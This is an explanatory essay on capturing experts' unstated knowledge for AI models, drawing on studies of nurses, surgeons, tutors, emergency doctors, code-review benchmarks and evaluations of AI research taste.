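Nursing textbooks of the time tended to list the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The interviews supplied that order and three rules. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, looks for more. Two or more of these together with signs of infection usually lead the nurse to alert a doctor or senior nurse. Any late sign, such as a hard abdomen, requires a doctor at once.

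A hospital could paste these rules into a model's instructions. But one of the signs of infection is "look of the baby", and the rules do not explain what that look is. Militello found few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with less experience, perhaps because even those five had spent at least two years in nursing, or because the interviews missed what sets the best nurses apart. The study stopped before the fifth step, so nobody knows how well the rules would have worked on new patients.

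If an expert's memories are poor or no suitable incident comes to mind, the interviewer can ask them to think aloud while doing the job, although this captures only what the expert is aware of at the time. The interviewer can also have the expert work through a simulated case and question them about it afterwards. The interviewer doesn't have to be a specialist researcher. Militello gave 23 psychology students a six-hour workshop in a simplified version of these methods, and they then got relevant and accurate material from firefighters and naval technicians.

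### How much experts leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much experts leave out when they explain what they do. They filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were reputed to be outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be thorough. Interviews about the recordings then produced a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decision points. The most thorough surgeon explained how to do 50% of the steps and mentioned 43% of the decisions. The other two explained 30% and 26% of the steps, and mentioned 25% and 38% of the decisions.

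The checklist came from the same three surgeons, and a single analyst did the scoring. The paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in one place and 16 in another. Some of the omitted steps, such as obtaining the patient's consent, are so obvious that a surgeon may have seen no need to mention them. The omissions therefore include things the surgeons could have said without help.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) repeated the exercise with an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck, and three more surgeons helped establish the full list of steps. On average, the three teachers omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In a later interview, they covered 44% of the list when they described the operation without prompting, and 66% after questioning.

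A review, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, says that medical experts fail to describe about 70% of critical decisions. These two studies can't support such a precise figure, because each had three teachers, both took place at the same university, and the list for the neck operation contained only five decisions. They do show that experts trying to be complete can leave out more than half of what they know, and that questioning recovers part of it.

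Even under questioning, the average surgeon missed a third of the list, which is a good reason to interview several people. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* gives the interview methods of seven surgical training studies, and all seven interviewed more than one person. Three of them used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts comment on a draft in rounds until they agree. This work takes time, and Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on the colonoscopy alone. The effort seems worthwhile for human learners. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis in which training based on such interviews raised results by 0.87 standard deviations, enough to lift an average learner above roughly four-fifths of the comparison group. A model might gain more or less from the same text.

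Checking the result on new cases is harder than it sounds. Militello helped a children's hospital in Cincinnati turn interviews with 14 doctors into simulated cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors often recognise late. Cold hands and feet had turned out to be a useful sign, so the team wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice. Eighteen doctors then worked through the cases and recognised sepsis in 19 of 54 attempts. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, which Militello counts as evidence that the cases capture expertise. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 13.8, so the experts may have been no better than the novices. The hospital still uses the cases, and its teachers say that trainees have improved. A team writing instructions for a model can run a much larger test, because a model can work through hundreds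 of cases.

### Letting a model infer the method

Since experts do more than they can explain, a record of what they did may hold knowledge that an interview would miss. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing collection of conversations in which a primary school pupil makes a mistake. Each comes with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers who made the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their method into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

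Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. A typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking questions that lead the pupil to the mistake, and encouraging another attempt. The researchers compared this guidance with the experts' three steps, with two other versions written by GPT-4o, and with no guidance.

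In the first of two tests, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen before. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o then scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own for sounding human.

| Guidance | Model's replies: points above no guidance | Novices in the group | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
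|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |

The guidance that GPT-4o wrote freely from the conversations did best in both tests. It beat the experts' own guidance by 0.25 points in the test with the model and 0.52 points in the test with novices, both statistically significant differences. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell, as Polanyi argued, and that a model can put some of that knowledge into words.

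The format of the guidance may explain much of the difference. The experts' framework lists about ten strategies and ten intentions to choose from, including "encourage the student", but it does not tell a beginner what to write. When GPT-4o had to fit what it had learned from the same conversations into three steps, its guidance was not significantly better than the experts' in either test.

It is also unclear how much of what the model found was tacit. Its guidance scored higher than the experts' mainly on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant in either test. About 60% of the replies by novices with the best guidance opened with something like "Good try", compared with 40% for the guidance written without conversations, but teachers already know to praise effort. General tips from two American colleges' teaching websites scored about as well overall when GPT-4o used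 them. But the guidance from the conversations beat those tips on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, which is the best evidence that the model had learned something specific to teaching maths.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o graded the replies after writing the guidance and many of the replies itself. Cho and colleagues repeated the scoring with a model from another company, and the whole first test with two other models, and got broadly similar results. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 replies. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality closest to a teacher's skill. The expert teachers' own replies scored just 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance. Either the model was already almost as good as the teachers, or the scores do not measure something that good teachers do. The experiment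 did not measure whether any pupil learned more.

More conversations produced better guidance until the gains levelled off. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning how experts decide and not just copying their style, but a model that only copied style would also improve with more examples. A much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did not improve with any of the guidance.

An organisation with good records can therefore have a model write the first draft and ask its experts to correct it. People often find it easier to spot a wrong rule than to state the right one, and correcting a draft takes far less than 30 hours.

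### Piecing together what many employees know

Often no single expert has all the knowledge. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a program that questions employees one at a time to find out what a table of company data means. It asks a question, adds the answer to its description of the table, scores the new description out of ten and lists what is still missing. Then it either asks the same person another question or moves on to someone else, starting with anyone a colleague has mentioned.

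Zuin and colleagues tested the program in 864 simulations of companies with 20, 75 or 200 staff, and the model GPT-4o mini played every employee. One employee started with complete knowledge of the table, and each fact then spread among colleagues like an infection. The rate at which people passed a fact on fell with time *t* according to

β(*t*) = β₀*e*^(−γ*t*)

where β₀ is the initial rate and γ determines how quickly it falls. Most employees ended up with a few facts or none.

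The program's final description mentioned every column of the table in 94.9% of the runs, but the program knew the columns from the start and only had to find out what they meant. A model that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.7 for coherence. In companies of 200 employees, the program met the one fully informed employee in only 14% of runs. It usually had to assemble its description from fragments that other employees knew, which took about 36 visits on average.

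The simulation tests whether a program can find the people who know something, but not whether those people can explain it, because the simulated employees had their knowledge in writing. They were also always available to talk and had no jobs to lose. Zuin and colleagues had begun trying the program on real staff at Kunumi, the company that funded the work, and reported better documentation but gave no figures.

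### Recording people at work, and why they may hold back

Employers can also record what people do without asking them anything. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents to carry out everyday computer tasks. It argued that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. An employee petition gathered more than 1,500 signatures, and Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Three weeks later it paused the whole programme because sensitive data had been exposed, Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. By September the programme was suspended, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into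 AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) mentions the protests and an internal leak of the collected data.

Even a complete recording would show only which buttons a planner pressed, not why, and employees may have good reason to withhold the explanation. Someone who alone knows how a system works is hard to dismiss and in a good position to ask for a rise. Explaining it to a model permanently gives up that advantage, and the employer gets most of the benefit. How often people withhold knowledge for this reason is unknown. The petition at Meta is not clear evidence either way, because people can object to keystroke logging on privacy grounds alone. Withholding would also be hard to detect from gaps in someone's account, since the surgeons left out more than half of their decisions with no obvious motive to hide anything.

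Incentives affect what people say about their work. An expert whose job is at risk has reason to say that a judgement cannot be written down, while a manager who wants to cut costs has reason to claim that the manual already covers it. Anyone deciding between them should rely on a test with new cases.

Employers can give people less reason to hold back what they know. They can agree in advance what will happen to contributors' jobs, pay for the time that explaining takes, or use the results first to train new colleagues. Employees have to be able to believe these promises, since the employer keeps the knowledge even if it later breaks its word. Working from existing records, as Cho and colleagues did, depends less on people's willingness to explain what they know. But employees who find out that a model is learning from their messages can switch to phone calls.

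### Knowledge that leaves no record

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that much local knowledge never reaches a training set, however willing people are to share it. Models learn from what Shaw calls "digital shadows", the traces that work happens to leave in records. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just brought all the site's data together in one control room. The company had less control over the plant than it expected. Experienced operators used to anticipate trouble from an unfamiliar smell or a change in sound as they walked around, and they couldn't do that from the control room.

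The reasons behind decisions are also easily lost. Shaw notes that several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to work out a program's design from its code. They largely succeeded in identifying the parts and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the ideas behind the structure. Often only the people who built the system remember those ideas, and people who build software change jobs frequently.

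Shaw is right that training sets lack this knowledge, but a model can still acquire some of it later. Jiang and colleagues' coding agent recovered unwritten conventions by comparing its own attempts with existing code. An interviewer who asks the plant's operators about past faults may learn which sound worried them, and the company can then install a microphone to pick it up. Some knowledge will appear in neither the records nor the interviews. People may notice it is missing only when a model that has received everything else still makes mistakes an experienced person would not.

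### Giving the model reasons as well as rules

People who can state a rule still have to word it so that a model applies it as they intended. Shaw retells a forty-year-old example of how this can fail. The requirements for a computer controlling a chemical reactor said that if a fault occurred, it should leave all controlled variables as they were. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst, the substance that drives the reaction. The engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean conditions such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean settings such as the valve's position. The computer therefore left the valve open, and the reactor overheated. If the rule had included its purpose of keeping the reaction stable, the programmers might have noticed that an open valve would defeat it.

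OpenAI has put more emphasis on explained principles in its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. The October 2026 revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and care, and drops many detailed instructions on style. It keeps firm limits, and models should still normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement for situations that the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter during training.

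A hospital could do the same on a small scale by telling its scheduling model that planners refuse some swaps so that the same nurses don't always have to give way. That reason covers situations nobody thought to list, but the model may interpret it differently from the planners. Before the model handles real rotas, the planners can test it on invented awkward requests and reword whatever it misunderstood.

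## Measuring how much of a judgement can be stated or learned from examples

A hospital that has interviewed its planners and written down their rules can test how much of their judgement the rules cover, provided it has good records of past decisions. It can build one program that predicts the planners' decisions from the written rules and another that learns to predict them from the past decisions. If the second program does much better on new cases, the written rules have left something out.

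Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They gathered 2.8 million texts from software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour, along with 317 million of people's judgements of them, mostly as totals of votes, likes and citations. They turned this data into 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a software project accepted a code change, a conference accepted a paper, or readers voted for a short story.

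The study used real outcomes instead of collecting ratings. This is an advantage because people who know that researchers are watching tend to fall back on criteria they can state. But real outcomes also depend on things unrelated to quality, such as what time someone posted a story.

### Three ways to predict a choice

Spangher and colleagues compare three kinds of predictor:

- Programs check what a computer can establish mechanically. For a code change, they check whether it makes a failing test pass and whether it breaks a test that used to pass.
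- Programs and rubrics together add criteria in words. A language model scores each text on criteria such as whether every step of a proof follows from the one before, and a second model learns how much weight each score deserves.
- The full model learns from the texts and their recorded outcomes, with or without the criterion scores attached, whichever works better. It can use anything in a text that helps it predict, including qualities that nobody has named.

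The researchers measure each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly selected item that people chose than to a randomly selected item that they did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every such pair correctly gives an AUC of 1. The main results cover the 28 tasks for which they had a full model.

### Missing criteria and misleading cues

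The full model could beat the rubrics just because nobody had thought of the right criteria, so Spangher and colleagues searched for criteria with four automated methods. In one, a language model reads examples and their outcomes and proposes criteria that would separate the chosen from the rest. It is then given the cases those criteria got wrong and proposes more. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guides and the rules of online communities. One task concerns upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC on that task from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

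To estimate what a longer search would add, they adapted a method that ecologists use to work out how many species they have yet to see. If most of the animals in the latest traps belong to known species, few species probably remain. For criteria, the estimate is

value still missing ≤ *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

where *G* is the improvement in AUC from the latest round of searching and *μ* is the share of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose the latest round added 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new. Further searching would then add at most 0.006 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.004.

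The estimate assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria early, so it would be wrong if every method missed an important one. The researchers tested it by stopping their searches early at 30 points, and each time the actual gain from searching further stayed within the estimated limit. For five tasks, including the one on citations of research papers, the limit is high enough that more searching might still narrow the gap noticeably.

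The opposite danger is that the full model predicts well for the wrong reasons. On a question-and-answer site, for example, an answer may collect votes because it was posted first. To find such cues, the researchers shuffled the words of each text and checked whether a feature still predicted the outcome. If it did, it was picking up length, vocabulary or formatting. They also checked whether each feature still predicted the outcome among items of similar length, date or topic. A language model then judged whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it appeared. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the procedure detected the mark.

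Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a story's length could be a distraction or part of what readers enjoy, depending on what one wants to measure, and no statistical test can settle that.

### The articulated share of story upvotes

For story upvotes, programs alone reach an AUC of 0.609, programs and rubrics reach 0.665, and the full model reaches 0.792. Since guessing already gives 0.5, only the part above 0.5 counts as prediction. The articulated share is the part that the stated criteria recover, divided by the part that the full model recovers:

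(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

Much depends on how one treats misleading cues. The 0.792 is the full model's score before the researchers subtracted the effect of 70 such cues. Afterwards it falls to 0.737, and the share rises:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.737 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.237 ≈ 70%

Spangher and colleagues report 57%, which pairs the rubrics with the uncorrected score. The 70% figure is also imperfect, because it compares a corrected score with an uncorrected one and because the correction removes some real quality, since a better story may happen to be longer. Another way to make the comparison fair is to give the rubric-based predictor the misleading cues too. Its AUC then rises to about 0.69, and the full text still adds about 0.10. Stories therefore have a gap with either method, though perhaps a smaller one than the published share suggests.

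The researchers applied this correction to 13 tasks, and the full model stayed ahead of the rubrics in only three. These were story upvotes, citations of research papers and, by a negligible margin, a task about public comments on proposed regulations. In the other ten, the full model fell to the rubrics' level or below. Spangher and colleagues consider those ten results uninformative because the correction is so severe. Evidence from three tasks supports this view, since correcting for randomly shuffled cues, which carry no information, produced between 42% and 73% of the drop. But if the ten results are uninformative, they also can't show that the full model outperforms the rubrics. The claim that stated criteria fall short in every field therefore rests largely on scores without this correction.

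### Results by field and by who decides

The table gives the uncorrected AUCs for some of the tasks, with the articulated share calculated as above.

| What people decided | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for a short story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of a research paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Merging a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
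| Votes for an answer to a maths question | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| A US agency's response to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Accepting an answer to a programming question | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Homepage placement of a news story | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

The gap between what stated criteria can predict and what the full model can predict is largest in fiction and academic peer review. In software, mathematics, law and journalism, stated criteria typically recover at least 85% of what the full model can predict, although some individual tasks fall well below that. Criteria such as misdirection before a reveal predict the popularity of jokes rather well when a language model applies them, but much less well when a program does. The result for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected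 it to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

The articulated share can be high even when nothing predicts the decision well. For accepted answers to maths questions, the share is 92%, but the rubrics score only 0.632 and the full model 0.644. Neither predictor finds in the text whatever else makes a person accept one answer over another. An organisation that measures its own articulated share should therefore also check the full model's score.

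Stated criteria come closest to the full model when editors or juries pick a few winners, and they fall furthest behind when a crowd votes. The share they capture also tends to be lower where more people take part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which a community holds through its shared practice. The evidence for that connection is thin, because the number of people mostly reflects the type of decision, and for upvotes and citations it is the outcome being predicted. A simpler explanation is that juries have to defend their choices and so favour criteria they can state, while people who upvote don't have to give a reason.

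Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which posts the moderators of four Reddit forums would remove. With one set of weights for all four forums, the rubrics reached an AUC of only 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. With separate weights for each forum, they reached between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the apparent gap arose because the forums disagreed about which stated criteria mattered most. A hospital group that pools the rotas of all its wards could make the same mistake, and conclude that planners' judgement cannot be put into words when the wards have different priorities. However, separate weights did not narrow the gap in any of eight other tasks.

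The researchers gave the rubric-based citation predictor a crude memory of how similar papers had fared. This closed 46% of the gap without adding any criterion, but the same kind of memory did not improve predictions for jokes. The citation rubrics had lacked, among other things, knowledge of the field around the paper, which an organisation can supply by letting a model look up comparable past cases.

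### The cost of choosing by rubric

Organisations often use criteria to pick one option from several, so Spangher and colleagues also measured how often each predictor picks what people picked. The rubric-based predictor and the full model each picked one text from groups of competing texts, such as all the answers to one question. For citations, the full model's pick matched people's recorded choice more often by 17 percentage points. When the two picks differed, the full model's pick matched people's choice 4.4 times as often as the rubric-based pick. The full model's advantage was 11 points for conference acceptance and 6 points for story upvotes, and it did better in 13 of 16 tasks.

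A small gap in AUC doesn't guarantee a small loss from choosing by rubric. On maths questions, the gap is smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but the loss was about 7 points for accepted answers and only 1 for votes. The loss is greater when the candidates are close together, because a slight misjudgement can then change the winner.

The researchers also had three language models write stories and compared the ones each predictor ranked highest. The rubrics gave higher scores for rising tension, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. On average, the full model's top story beat about 70% of the stories in the rubrics' ranking, but the rubrics' top story beat only about 60% in the full model's ranking. Spangher and colleagues infer that training a model to satisfy rubrics would gradually remove qualities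 that readers value but nobody has stated. That is plausible, and it would help explain why so much AI-written prose reads alike. But no person judged these stories, and the researchers did not test the inference by training a model on the rubrics.

### Better models, and whether the gap is tacit knowledge

All these figures come from models that are small by late-2026 standards. The full model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B. On some tasks, including story upvotes, it was still improving when the training data ran out, but on others, such as press releases, more data had stopped helping well before then. A better full model could predict more and so lower the articulated share, which is why Spangher and colleagues treat their shares as upper limits.

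A better model could also apply the rubrics more skilfully, which would raise the share. The researchers tried judges from several model families and rewrote the instructions to suit each one. For conference acceptance, the best combination raised the rubrics' score to 0.694, well short of the full model's 0.777. They estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 on any task, but they extrapolated that figure from open models much weaker than today's best. A criterion such as "likely to be shared" is useful only to a reader who knows what people share, so a model with more knowledge of a field can work from vaguer criteria.

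No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. A good editor might name something the automated search missed, although in Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment the model's guidance was better than the experts' own. For these reasons, an articulated share describes particular models at a particular time, and an organisation that relies on one should measure it again when it changes models.

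Spangher and colleagues tested explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge and rejected most of them. For example, the gap was no larger on texts that the model could have seen before its training on the task. They still do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. The unexplained part may include tacit knowledge, but it may also include undiscovered misleading cues or habits that people would disown if someone pointed them out. A crowd's votes may also form a pattern that no single voter knows.

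Even if the gap is tacit knowledge, it is not a direct reason to keep a person in charge, because the full model learned that knowledge from examples. A low articulated share is a reason not to rely on instructions and rubrics alone, and to train on past decisions where enough exist. Spangher and colleagues suggest leaving a judgement to people when learning from examples fails too. That advice needs care, because a decision that no model can predict may depend on knowledge only the person has, on facts missing from the record, or just on the person's mood that day.

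### When the task leaves things out

Researchers usually test models on tasks that somebody has described fully. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience had based on their own work. The best models of the time were approaching the experts in the quality of their work. The OpenAI researchers also found that models did better when the task came with more context. A high score on such a test may therefore partly reflect the work of the professionals who wrote the tasks, since they decided what a capable outsider would need to know. In an ordinary office, a manager may leave out that information, asking only for "the usual report" and assuming that the rest is obvious.

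In software, researchers can measure what an automatic check leaves out. Companies have often tested their coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that an agent passes if its code passes the project's tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked people who maintain such projects whether they would accept the agents' code. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency by having them also review code written by people.

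Not all of these rejections reflect unwritten standards. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the maintainers complained about code quality, but also about changes that broke other parts of the project or failed to do the main job. Better tests could catch broken code without relying on taste. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally receive comments and try again. For this reason, METR does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The result also covers only agents from between mid-2024 and late 2025.

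Tests can also reject a solution that works just as well as the developer's own, because developers often write them to confirm one particular change, as OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks. The problem descriptions came from long exchanges between people who already knew the project, and don't always match what the tests check. This fits Spangher and colleagues' result for merged code, where programs that included such tests predicted the maintainers' decision only slightly better than chance.

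### Research taste

Researchers often call the ability to tell which experiments are worth running "taste", and few can give rules for it. AI companies already delegate a good deal of their research to models, so several groups have tried to measure how much of this judgement the models have acquired.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. It uses eight problems in AI research, such as training a model on text or making one resist harmful requests. The model under test only describes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports the results, so programming skill hardly affects the outcome. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for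 comparison.

The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same result. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches with 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), without anyone having to explain taste to it. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

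The test covers only part of what researchers mean by taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. None of the 540 final model submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts, like the stronger models, combined published methods.

The experts had one clear advantage. The best of them first measured how much their results varied by chance from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. Measuring this variation can be described in one sentence, so an instruction might be enough to get the model to do it.

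Every problem in TasteVal came with a quick and accurate score, which real research seldom offers. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems and told the models only in general terms what to aim for. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had access to the score while they worked.

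In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents far more freedom. They had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 work for six days on the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled those of the original authors. But when those authors reviewed the agents' papers, they rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

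The two agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

The agents had criteria, because each could send its draft to an AI reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. For example, one author complained that an agent had picked the traits it studied by hand, and the AI reviewer had made the same criticism. But the AI reviews listed such fatal flaws alongside many trivial ones, and the agents lacked a sense of which objection mattered most. They responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. The reviewer's judgement is also unproven, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected good ones as well.

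Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. Newer models might do better, but the model's age does not explain the contrast with TasteVal, because Claude Opus 4.8 was also tested on it. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. A model can therefore choose the next experiment well when a score shows its progress, and still fail when it has to decide what would count as an answer.

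A model's ideas can be sound without being original. *rTaste* (2026) examined the small experiments that models propose after reading a recent paper. Most were sound, but most either checked the paper's claims or extended them in ways that many researchers would have thought of. Researchers did not do the same exercise, so it is unclear whether they would have been more original.

Experts also disagree about which research is worth doing, which limits how well a model can learn their taste. Anthropic built a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Although it looked for pairs on which people agree, it estimates that another researcher would prefer the same proposal only 77% of the time.

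## Testing whether a person knows something the model does not

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. The formula gives a high probability, but an observer knows the man has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have influenced it.

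People who override an AI system often believe they know something important that the system doesn't take into account. A planner who rejects a rota because two nurses quarrelled yesterday does know such a thing. If the planner's only reason is vague unease, they may still have picked up on something real, or they may just be adding errors. An organisation can find out which by comparing its planners' past judgements with what happened afterwards.

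### The record of formulas against experts

Meehl's book also reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the formulas forecast more accurately in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

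A 1970 experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg suggests why experts with more information can do worse. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then built a formula that copied the clinician's weighting of the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas the clinicians sometimes departed from their usual weighting and mostly added noise when they did.

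Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts but mostly agreed. People can develop skilled intuition only in an environment that offers reliable cues, and only through long practice there with quick, clear feedback. A nurse can learn the early signs of infection in a newborn because the signs exist and the baby soon gets better or worse. A trader can't learn to pick shares from public information in the same way, because share prices already reflect whatever is useful in that information.

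The same person can meet these conditions for one task and fail them for another. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. People are poor at noticing where their own skill stops, so Kahneman and Klein advise against relying on how confident an expert feels. This agrees with the nurse-scheduling study in the first section, where confidence was not reliably related to performance.

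These conditions suggest where skill is likely to develop, but a skilled person may still add nothing to a particular model, because the model may have learned the same cues.

### Looking for added information instead of accuracy

Comparing accuracy doesn't settle it either, because someone who is less accurate than a model may still know something useful. Suppose that an outcome *Y* depends on recorded facts *X*, on something unrecorded *U*, and on chance:

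*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

The model has only *X*, but uses it precisely. The expert can see both, but registers only whether each is high (+1) or low (−1), and is inconsistent as well:

expert's judgement *Ŷ* = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + noise

The expert's crude estimates contain information about *U* that no model could get from *X*, even when they are much less accurate than the model's estimates.

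Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and propose a test for such information. They ask whether the person's judgement still helps to predict the outcome once the recorded facts are known. If it doesn't, then

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

which means that the outcome and the judgement are independent of each other, given the facts. The test looks for evidence against this statement:

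1. Collect past cases, each with the recorded facts, the person's judgement and the outcome.
2. Pair cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as nearly identical as possible.
3. Count the person's errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two judgements, so that each case receives the one the person made about its twin. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat the fourth step many times, and work out how often the swapped judgements do as well as the real ones.

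The test swaps a person's judgements between cases that have the same recorded facts. If the person relied only on those facts, it should make no difference which case received which judgement. If swapping nearly always makes the errors worse, the person was telling apart cases that look the same on record.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A council wants to know whether its caseworker sees anything in families that its risk model misses. It pairs families with matching records and keeps the pairs in which a child came to harm in only one family and the caseworker had rated only one as high risk. (In all other pairs, a swap leaves the number of errors unchanged.) There are 200 such pairs, and the caseworker had given the high rating to the right family in 124 of them. Guessing would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of

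√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7

The result is about 3.4 standard deviations above chance. Guessing would produce a result this high less than once in a thousand attempts, so the caseworker almost certainly knows something that is not in the record.

A smaller advantage takes far more cases to detect. If the caseworker were right in 55% of such pairs, the council would need about 400 pairs for the expected result to be two standard deviations above chance.

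### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, adds up points for measurements such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return within 30 days.

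| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
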